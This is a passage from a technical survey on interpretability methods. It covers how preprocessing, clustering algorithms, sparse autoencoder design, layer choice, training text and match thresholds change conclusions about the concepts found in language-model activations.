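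$$\mathbf{z} = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here the columns of E are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. After whitening, the variance is 1 in every direction.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Partner of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 10.05 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 1.00 | C |
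| Cosine similarity after centring | 0.92 | −0.98 | B |
| Euclidean distance without the third coordinate | 1.41 | 1.00 | C |
| Euclidean distance after standardising | 2.45 | 2.45 | tie |

An analyst could defend any row of this table. The best choice depends on whether the large coordinate carries information the network uses, and the three points don't show that.

### Dominant dimensions in real networks

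Real activations often contain such a coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models, then removed the single dimension that contributed most and computed the similarities again. The new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and only 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet. The figure was 99.8% in Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, so Ward clustering has the same problem unless the analyst rescales first.

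Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also matter to the network, by setting them to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. The values in these "rogue" dimensions mostly depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

Preprocessing also changed a conclusion about what the last layers of these models encode. Earlier studies had found that similarities in these layers barely matched human judgments of word similarity, which suggested that the layers had lost information about word meaning. After standardising, Timkey and van Schijndel found that late layers matched human judgments about as well as middle layers, or better. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions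 had a large variance across tokens as well as a large mean.

Newer models have the problem too, often in a more extreme form. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. The cause is a small number of enormous values, called massive activations, which the network uses to direct surplus attention to certain tokens, often the first one. These values carry little information about what a word means.

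A single token or dimension can make activations look much more similar than they otherwise would. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged token activations over a text and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. One early token caused this, so the researchers left out the first position. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that Gemma 3 models use for negation in four languages. In the 4B and 12B models, single dimensions made the languages look much more alike, so the researchers set those dimensions to zero before comparing.

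The severity varies a lot, though. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single dimension held only about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. A single dimension's share is a milder measure than a principal component's, since a component can combine many dimensions, but the choice of tokens may matter even more. Leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An analyst therefore can't assume that a remedy for one model will work in another.

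### Preprocessing for sparse autoencoders

An SAE has no distance setting, but its reconstruction error is a squared Euclidean distance, so a dominant direction distorts it as well. Suppose one direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly. The fraction of the remaining variance left unexplained is then larger than the reported fraction by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

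At w₁ = 0.97, roughly the value for GPT-2, the factor is 33. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The study also compared several remedies. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside that direction by 37.6%. Whitening cut it by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value. Rescaling each activation to a common average and length increased the error outside the dominant direction by almost half. In GPT-2, removing the direction or whitening changed this error by less than 3%.

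Discarding tokens with extreme activations from the training data slightly reduced the SAE's error on ordinary GPT-2 tokens. But on all tokens, including the extreme ones, its error was 3.5 times the total variance, far worse than always predicting the average activation.

Whitening also affects how useful the latents are. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. They tested how well a single latent could predict the label in 35 classification tasks. Whitening raised average accuracy from about 75% to 81%, both for SAEs with a sparsity penalty and for those with a fixed number of active latents. Explained variance fell by about four percentage points. Whitening also made SAEs with a penalty much better at removing unwanted correlations, such as that between gender and profession,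 but had no significant effect on this in SAEs with a fixed number of active latents.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest whitening as a default when interpretability matters more than reconstruction. The main risk they identify is that whitening gives every direction equal weight, so it can amplify directions that contain only noise, and the SAE may use latents to represent them.

### What clustering algorithms assume

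Even with the distance fixed, different algorithms tend to produce different clusters. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It is designed to minimise W(K), the distortion used in the elbow method. The boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centres, which suits round clusters of similar width. When a wide cluster lies beside a narrow one, k-means assigns some points at the wide cluster's edge to the narrow cluster.

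K-means also tends to produce clusters with similar numbers of points, which is a problem for language because a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose one word occurs 1,000 times, and splitting its occurrences into two clusters reduces each one's squared distance to its cluster centre by 0.1. The split lowers the distortion by 100. Merging two rare words that occur once each, at a distance of 4 from each other, raises it by only 8. K-means therefore favours splitting the common word and merging the rare ones, even though both changes are wrong.

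Ward's criterion has a similar bias, because it too keeps the spread around cluster centres small. In its formula, the cost of a merge is multiplied by |A||B|/(|A|+|B|). That factor is 0.5 for two single points and 50 for two clusters of 100 points each, so Ward's method puts off merging large clusters. Average linkage has no such factor. It merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average:

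$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{\mathbf{a}\in A}\sum_{\mathbf{b}\in B} d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

It therefore doesn't require a compact cluster around a centre, and a large cluster can keep growing while rare items stay on their own.

Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026), in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, tested how much this matters in speech. They took activations from WavLM, a speech model, for spoken words with known boundaries, and used each algorithm to sort these segments into word types without labels. They set the number of clusters to 8,372, the true number of English word types in the recordings, so that differences between the results could not come from granularity.

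One score measured whether each cluster contained segments that sounded alike, and a second measured whether all occurrences of a word ended up in the same cluster. K-means scored 87.9 out of 100 on the first but only 26.1 on the second, because it scattered common words over many clusters. Average linkage scored 91.3 and 52.7. Graph clustering, which links similar segments and then looks for densely linked groups, scored 90.4 and 54.2. The table gives the combined scores, including those for two languages WavLM had not been trained on.

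| Segments | K-means | Average linkage | Graph clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 40.3 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| English syllables, found automatically | 19.7 | 35.1 | 37.0 |
| Afrikaans words | 23.7 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| French words | 17.2 | 33.1 | 30.8 |

K-means also produced clusters of nearly uniform size, while the other two methods came much closer to the true distribution, in which a few words are common and many are rare. An analyst who used only k-means might conclude that WavLM fails to group the occurrences of common words, when much of the failure comes from the algorithm.

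An earlier paper by the same team, *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025), seems to contradict this. It reports controlled experiments in which the activations, not the clustering methods, kept the word lists from being perfect. Both results can hold if the activations limit how good the word lists can be and k-means falls well short of that limit.

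Slabbert and colleagues did not test Ward's method, so it is unclear whether the BERT clusters described earlier suffer from the same scattering. The closest evidence for text shows a much smaller effect. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) clustered 52,997 occurrences of nouns using activations from BERT Large and compared the clusters with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. When they clustered all occurrences together, k-means scored 0.56 and agglomerative clustering 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Clustering each word's occurrences separately and then merging the results raised the scores to 0.64 and 0.66.

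Liétard and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations don't form the nearly spherical groups that k-means assumes. That may be true, but gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 are weak evidence for it. Treating every word as its own concept scored 0.61, because 88% of the concepts in the data were expressed by only one word. When they clustered each word separately without merging, k-means scored higher, at 0.71 against 0.67.

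### What an SAE architecture assumes

Switching from clustering to an SAE replaces these assumptions with others. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied the region of activation space where a latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's values exceeds a cut-off, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. For a latent in either SAE to respond to just one concept, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

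A single latent can't always isolate a concept. If three concepts lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no single latent can isolate the middle one.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents, so the regions where latents are active can take more flexible shapes, and TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts are equally complex.

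Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents achieved a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable concept, but never scored above 0.5 on a concept that no flat boundary could isolate. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded that concept's number of dimensions, while the other architectures used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

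Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the Euclidean distance from an activation to a set of learned points and activates the latents of nearby points. It scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test. On activations from an image model, it had the most selective latents for all ten image classes. Its success on the artificial tests is unsurprising, because the researchers designed both SpaDE and those tests around the same two properties. They don't present it as the best SAE for every purpose. It relies on concepts being separable by distance, and it sometimes splits one concept into several.

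SpaDE resembles k-means in this respect, and it differs from ordinary SAEs in the same way that Euclidean distance differs from cosine similarity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. A concept treated as a direction can be present at any strength, whereas methods that use points place every reconstruction somewhere between those fixed points.

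Smaller design decisions also affect the geometry of the concepts found. Some SAEs use the same vectors to detect latents and to reconstruct activations from them. Suppose an activation contains two latents with strengths z₁ and z₂, and their directions, each of length 1, have a cosine similarity of ρ. Without a correction, the detector for the first latent outputs z₁ + ρz₂ instead of z₁, which is wrong unless ρ is zero. Training therefore pushes the directions of latents that are often active together towards right angles. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, confirmed this in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. When they allowed an offset, a free scale or separate detection vectors, more of the overlap remained. Two analysts could disagree about whether two concepts are related in the network simply because their SAEs have different detectors.

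### A test with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, rather than the number for each input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the analyst's choices of size and sparsity matched the data.

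When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. The rarest appeared about three times in a million inputs, so missing them hardly affected the average error. K-means has much the same weakness with rare words because it also minimises total squared error.

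Korznikov and colleagues, who also tested SAEs with randomly frozen parts, attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. The limit also suits these data because every activation contains roughly 20 features. In the tests by Hindupur and colleagues, where concepts differed in complexity, the same limit was a disadvantage. The two studies are a good reason not to call any architecture the best without saying what kind of data it is for.

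The recovery rates don't transfer to real models, whose features are neither random nor independent of one another. But four SAEs with nearly the same explained variance recovered very different shares of the true features, so an analyst who picks an architecture for a real model by explained variance may well pick a bad one.

### A case where the choice mattered little

Some results hold across these choices. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether clusters of activations in an image classifier are easier to interpret than single neurons. They ran k-means with cosine similarity and 128, 256 or 512 clusters. For each cluster and each neuron, they measured the similarity among the images that activated it most strongly. Clusters scored higher than neurons, and the number of clusters made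 no difference.

Klindt and colleagues also varied the measure of similarity between images, which is separate from the distance used for clustering. They compared images by average colour, by a neural network's estimate of visual similarity, and by whether they had the same label. With each measure, they tested whether a program could tell which of two new images would activate a cluster or neuron more strongly. The program did better for clusters than for neurons with all three measures, and the number of clusters again had no effect. The advantage was largest for colour and smaller for labels, so the finding that clusters do better is more robust than any estimate of how much better. The comparison did not vary the clustering algorithm's own distance measure, and it covered only a fourfold range in the number of clusters, which is fairly narrow. However, a claim that clusters do better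 than neurons requires much less of the analysis than a claim about which concepts the network contains.

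## How do the layer and the input text change the answer?

The two BERT studies described earlier disagree about how much grammar the model's clusters contain. Both used the same model, number of clusters and match threshold, but Dalvi and colleagues report match rates for the final layer, while Sajjad and colleagues average them over all layers. The studies also kept different words.

| Reference concept | Layer 12, words occurring 2 to 10 times | Average over layers, words occurring at least 10 times |
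|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 30% | 13% |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" or "past tense" | 10% | 7% |
| Capitalisation | 23% | 7–11% |
| WordNet categories | 3.9% | 11–21% |
| LIWC, a set of psychological word lists | 1.5% | 5–16% |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% | under 1% |

The ranges cover all seven ConceptX models, including BERT. At layer 12, clusters that match a part of speech outnumber those that match a WordNet category by almost eight to one, but in the averages the two are about equal or WordNet matches are more common.

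### How much of the gap comes from the layer?

Both studies found that clusters in the lower layers tend to group words by shared letters or dictionary meaning, and that grammatical clusters appear higher up. BERT starts from a vector for each word piece that does not depend on the sentence. WordNet and LIWC also classify words independently of the sentence, so they match the early clusters well. The part of speech of a word like "run" depends on the sentence, which later layers have more information about. Clusters that match capitalisation also appear higher up, probably because over 98% of them consist of named entities.

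Averaging over layers should therefore lower the rate for parts of speech and raise the rate for WordNet, as in the table. However, something besides the layer probably contributed, because otherwise the rate would have to change very sharply between layers. For a 12-layer average of 13% with 30% at layer 12, the other 11 layers must average about 11.5%. Sajjad and colleagues place the peak for grammar at layers 8 to 10. If those three layers also reached 30%, the remaining eight could average only 4.5%, even though layers 7 and 11 are right next to the peak.

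### How the word filter changes the clusters

If the two filters were applied to the same sentences, only words that occur exactly ten times would pass both. When Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with words that occur 2 to 10 times, the WordNet and LIWC curves changed slightly. They attribute the change to the large number of proper nouns in that second news sample. The 2022 BERT study kept words in the same frequency range, so its sample probably contained many proper nouns too.

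Names are capitalised and share a part-of-speech tag, so a sample full of names raises the match rates for capitalisation and part of speech. It lowers the rates for WordNet and LIWC, which mostly cover ordinary vocabulary. The word filter therefore shifts each of these four rates in the same direction as the choice of layer does, and the two effects can't be separated from the published figures. Running both filters at layer 12 and reporting the raw counts would separate them.

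Dalvi and colleagues used the filters because Ward clustering would have needed about 250,000 gigabytes of memory for the full sample of 5 million tokens. They considered other merging rules but noted that these involve their own assumptions about noise and the structure of the space.

Changing the kind of text can change which type of tag matches the most clusters. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, clustered the activations of the same BERT model on film reviews. Tags that mark the parts of a phrase matched 27.3% of clusters, semantic tags 23.5% and parts of speech 17.6%. In both news studies, parts of speech matched more clusters than either of the other two, and phrase tags matched at most 7%.

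Durrani and colleagues also used 600 clusters and a 95% threshold, but neither explains the rise in phrase tags, because larger clusters are harder to match and a stricter threshold can only lower match rates. The text and the selection of words are more likely causes. The concepts that Durrani and colleagues matched include determiners such as "the", which the 2022 BERT study had filtered out.

### Curves without a scale

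The layer-wise curves in both news studies are normalised. If n_c(l) is the number of clusters in layer l that match reference concept c, the plotted value is

$$\tilde{n}_c(l) = \frac{n_c(l)}{\max_{l'} n_c(l')}.$$

Every curve therefore peaks at 1, which makes it easy to see where in the network a concept is most common but hides how common it is. In ConceptX, LIWC categories match at most 65 clusters in any layer of multilingual BERT and 186 in uncased BERT, yet both curves reach the same height. The plots show each maximum beside its label, so a careful reader can recover the scale.

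For the same reason, the second news sample, like the 600-cluster run, tests only where grammatical clusters appear and not how many there are.

### One layer, the average or the best layer

An analyst who has results for every layer still has to decide which number to report. Consider an invented network with four layers:

| Reference concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
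| Parts of speech | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| WordNet categories | 40% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Parts of speech score much higher than WordNet in the last layer, about the same when averaged across layers, and lower when each concept is scored at its best layer. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The last layer shows how the network arranges words just before it produces its output. The average shows how common a concept is across the whole network, so a concept found in only one layer looks rare. First-word clusters, for example, appear mainly in BERT's last layers and almost vanish in the average.

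The match rate at the best layer shows whether a concept is prominent anywhere in the network. It is biased upwards because the analyst picks the highest of several noisy results, and a deeper network has more layers to pick from. An analyst who uses the best layer should choose it on one sample of text and report its match rate on another.

Some rules for choosing layers also favour particular findings. Kroeger and Bindschaedler start clustering an image classifier at the first hidden layer whose activations correlate with class separation, and in large models they then take every nth layer. This is reasonable for explaining a classifier's decisions, but it skips the layers where clusters are least likely to follow the classes. Clusters that follow the classes in the chosen layers are therefore weak evidence about the network as a whole.

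### Layer choice in newer models

No single layer works best in newer models either. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies several interpretability methods to language models trained to have a known property. One method, the logit lens, converts an activation directly into predictions about the next word. At layer 7, almost all its results were indistinguishable from noise, while later layers often gave a much clearer signal. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, worked better at the middle layer for models with an Italian-food property and at later layers for models with a military-submarine property. A researcher who tested only one layer could therefore reject a method that works at another.

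The layer also affects which SAE latents reappear in a second training run. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions were less likely to reappear than other latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that this problem disappeared at the final layer, where the dominant direction accounts for much less of the variance.

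Comparisons between layers are only informative if other settings stay fixed. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes eight SAEs, one for each layer of a language model, with 2,688 latents in the first two layers, 3,584 in the next three and 4,480 in the last three. The researchers varied the sizes because they expected deeper layers to contain more abstract and entangled concepts. But a larger dictionary tends to return more specific latents anyway, so comparing these SAEs can't test that expectation. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses a cleaner design that runs the same method separately at every layer. Its interpretability scores generally improved in the upper layers.

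### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the same neuron can appear to encode different concepts on different texts. They fed sentences to BERT and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

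The team then examined randomly chosen neurons using four text collections. For each neuron and collection, two annotators looked at the ten sentences with the highest activation. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space produced patterns at a similar rate, 82%.

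Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and nearby sentences within a region tend to share a topic. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often similar, but they come from a different region in each collection. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

Some patterns did generalise across collections of text. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed the test in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Testing on several collections thus eliminated most of the apparent concepts.

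The experiment used one activation per sentence, taken from a special token at the start, and covered only the last layer in detail. It matters for SAEs because researchers usually name a latent from the inputs that activate it most. One response is to count the sources of those inputs. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Two sources are better than one, but they can still share a topic or style.

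SAE latents can have a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 SAEs that indicate whether a question is answerable. The latents' performance on other datasets was inconsistent. A label such as "answerable question" may therefore describe a latent accurately on the dataset used to find it and poorly elsewhere.

### How training text changes an SAE

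The choice of text changed only how neuron 221 was interpreted, but it also determines which latents an SAE learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and the same training settings, but one was trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

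The researchers tested how well each SAE could reconstruct a direction associated with refusing requests. They calculated this direction as the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. This gap would have been hard to predict from ordinary reconstruction scores, since the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on chat text and the Pile SAE explained 75%.

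A likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so using a latent for them would barely reduce the training loss. The text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The researchers trained only one SAE per combination, so the seed could explain some of the difference, but a gap between one latent and more than 32 is hard to attribute to the seed alone.

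*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) compares the effect of the input text with the effects of other choices, using 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. It counts a latent in one SAE as matched if some latent in the other SAE has a sufficiently similar direction.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Children's stories or web text | 6–15% |
| Two collections containing web text | 24–29% |
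| Number of active latents | 33–56% |
| SAE architecture | 43–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | about 55% |

Changing the text had the largest effect. The percentages are probably too high, because several latents in one SAE could match the same latent in the other, but this affects every row. The results come from one small model, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

The training text also affects how often latents recur between seeds. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. For Pythia-2.8B, the pair shared 29% of latents when trained on text the model generated, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%.

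Cho and colleagues hoped that a model's own text would give more stable latents because it stays close to what the model has learned. It did give more stable latents than FLAN, but when they compared it with web data, the Pile gave slightly higher agreement between seeds in all five models. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the text was a good choice, because two SAEs trained on the same narrow corpus could agree closely and both fail to find the concept of refusal.

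Using more data or another standard corpus doesn't make the learned latents fully reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reproducible latents need more data than good reconstruction does. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that latents depended on the random seed at several layers and on two datasets.

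Some dependence on text is harmless. An SAE trained without chemistry texts will probably lack latents for chemistry, but that doesn't mean the network has learned no chemistry. A more worrying case is a latent that exists because a phrase is common in the training text, even though the network doesn't use it. Overlap between dictionaries can't distinguish these cases, but intervening on the latent can help.

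### What a checkable claim has to state

"Layer 12 of BERT" is ambiguous because papers count the model's layers differently. Sajjad and colleagues count 12, while Durrani and colleagues count 13 for the same size of model, presumably because they include the initial word vectors. An average over layers depends on whether those vectors are included.

The position within a layer also matters. In a transformer, attention and a feed-forward network each add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The Qwen SAEs read this stream before a layer, the SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* read it after one, and Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE on a feed-forward network. Analysts making a claim have to say which of these vectors they used.

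Analysts have to report which tokens they kept, including any frequency limits and whether they kept the first token, since dropping the first token can remove most of the variance in some models. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* shows that SAEs can also overfit to the text length used in training. On longer texts, latents that track a token's position respond as if the token were much earlier, and some latents for particular words start to activate on the wrong tokens.

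A claim also needs to name the corpus used to find the concepts and any other corpus used to test them. "30% of BERT's concepts are parts of speech" omits the corpus, the layer, the clustering method and the matching threshold. A checkable version would be "In the layer 12 output of cased BERT, 297 of 1,000 Ward clusters matched a part of speech at a 90% threshold, using open-class words that occurred 2 to 10 times in a sample of 250,000 sentences from 2018 news."

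## When does a cluster count as a match for a known concept?

Readers can't interpret the claim that 297 of 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech at a 90% threshold unless they know what the 90% is a share of. A cluster could match "noun" because 90% of its words are nouns, or because it contains 90% of all the nouns in the data. Whether a cluster counts as a match also depends on its size, how many labels the analyst tries, and who or what assigns the labels.

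### Share of the cluster or share of the concept

In simpler notation, the formula that Sajjad and colleagues print in the ConceptX preprint counts a cluster c as a match for a reference concept z if

$$\frac{|z^{-1} \cap c^{-1}|}{J} \ge \theta.$$

Here z⁻¹ is the set of distinct words with the tag z, and c⁻¹ is the set of distinct words in the cluster. The numerator is the number of words that both sets contain. J is the number of words in z⁻¹, and the threshold θ is 0.9. As printed, the formula requires a cluster to contain 90% of all nouns before it matches "noun".

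Elsewhere in the paper, the team divides by the size of the cluster instead. In their example of "good" and "great", the cluster matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives. The choice of denominator reverses the verdict on this small, pure cluster, and also on a large, mixed one. Suppose the data contain 2,000 adjectives and the 12 names of months:

| Cluster | Reference concept | Share of the cluster | Share of the reference concept |
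|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "great" | Adjective | 100% (match) | 0.1% (no match) |
| 3,000 mixed words, including all 12 months | Month | 0.4% (no match) | 100% (match) |

The printed formula cannot have produced the reported results. The ConceptX data contain ten occurrences of each word, so a word can appear in at most ten clusters. If a tag has J words, the clusters in a layer together contain those words at most 10J times. Under the formula, a matching cluster would need to contain at least 0.9J of the words, so no more than 11 clusters could match any one tag. With the 27 coarse part-of-speech tags that the team also tried, at most 297 of the 1,000 clusters could match. But Sajjad and colleagues report a 42% match for cased BERT, so presumably they divided by the size of the cluster and the printed formula is a slip.

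Durrani and colleagues reuse the function to compare clusters from a language model before and after further training. They define J as the size of the first concept, so the result can depend on the order. If all 20 words of one cluster also belong to a cluster of 100 words, the match is 100% when the small cluster comes first and 20% when the large one does.

Precision is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the reference concept, and recall is the share of the concept's members that fall in the cluster. Precision is a reasonable measure of whether clusters are pure, but it doesn't penalise a method that scatters nouns over a hundred clusters. A high match rate based on precision therefore doesn't show that the network keeps all nouns together.

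Whether a cluster matches a concept can also depend on whether tokens or distinct words are counted. If a cluster contains ten occurrences of "Paris" and one of "yellow", 91% of its tokens are names but only half of its distinct words are. It matches "name" under Dalvi and colleagues' rule, which counts tokens, but not under the ConceptX rule, which counts distinct words.

### Matches by chance

Small clusters can match a reference concept by luck. If a fraction p of all words are nouns, and a cluster contains n words drawn at random, the probability that it matches "noun" is

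$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{k=\lceil \theta n \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

where ⌈θn⌉ is the smallest whole number of nouns that reaches the threshold. With p = 0.4 and θ = 0.9, this gives:

| Words in the cluster | Nouns needed | Probability of a match | Expected matches in 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.16 | 160 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

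An analyst who divided the data into 1,000 random pairs of words could report that 16% of the clusters match "noun". This is more than the 13% of cased BERT's clusters that match any part of speech in ConceptX. Sajjad and colleagues called the scores of tiny clusters "high but wrong".

A minimum cluster size removes most of these chance matches. Durrani and colleagues count only concepts with more than five distinct words and use a 95% threshold. The smallest cluster they allow therefore has six words, and all six must be nouns for it to match "noun". The chance of that is 0.004, so they would expect at most two or three of their 600 clusters to match "noun" by luck.

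Chance probably explains few of the matches in ConceptX either. ConceptX clusters 25,000 words with ten occurrences each, which gives 250,000 tokens, or an average of 250 per cluster. Since no word occurs more than ten times, the average cluster has at least 25 distinct words. But many clusters could still be tiny, so the match rate is easier to trust when a paper also reports the distribution of cluster sizes.

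Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, because clustering groups similar vectors, and words can have similar vectors for reasons that have little to do with grammar, such as shared spelling. A network with random weights is a stricter baseline, since it can also produce high interpretability scores.

### Trying many labels

The calculation above covers only one label, but analysts usually accept any tag in a set. Suppose 40% of words are nouns, 20% verbs, 15% adjectives, 15% names and 10% adverbs. The probability that two random words share a tag is the sum of the squared fractions, or 0.255. The expected number of matches among 1,000 random pairs rises from 160 to 255.

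Adding more sets of tags also raises the match rate. ConceptX uses 48 part-of-speech tags, 73 semantic tags, 22 phrase tags and 1,272 tags from a more detailed grammar, as well as WordNet, LIWC, capitalisation and spelling. A cluster counts towards the overall match rate if it matches any of these, and 47.2% of clusters from cased BERT do. If ten independent sets each had a 5% chance of matching, about 40% of clusters would match at least one. The effect is smaller in ConceptX because its sets overlap a lot. For example, a person's name is also a proper noun and starts with a capital.

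Some labels are defined only after the analyst has seen the cluster. To test for shared spelling, Dalvi and colleagues look for the most common letter sequence among a cluster's words, ignoring single letters. This gives each cluster a very large number of possible labels. In BERT's final layer only 2% of clusters matched, so the flexibility did little harm there. Sajjad and colleagues found letter-sequence matches as high as 48%, which they attribute to the way multilingual models split words into small pieces. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how many of these matches come from searching so many possible labels.

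Combining tags creates even more labels. Sajjad and colleagues also tested whether a combination of part-of-speech tags covered 90% of a cluster's words. In cased BERT, 13% of clusters needed one tag, another 11% needed two and another 14% needed three, so allowing up to three tags raises the match rate from 13% to 38%. Many of the added matches are sensible, such as a cluster that contains several forms of the same kind of verb. However, 48 tags can form 17,296 triples, and any cluster with three words or fewer matches automatically.

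### Coarse and fine labels

Merging tags has a similar effect to combining them. It raised part-of-speech matches in ConceptX from 13% to 42%, as described earlier. When Dalvi and colleagues merged their tags into nine classes, the share of matching final-layer clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

The match rate in the 2022 BERT study is more than twice the ConceptX rate with fine tags, but only about a fifth higher with coarse tags. Much of the disagreement about grammar in BERT therefore concerns distinctions such as singular versus plural or common versus proper nouns. One likely reason is that the earlier study's sample contains many names. A cluster of names already matches the fine tag "proper noun", so using coarser tags doesn't add a match. The comparison is rough because the coarse tag sets differ in size and the studies use different layers.

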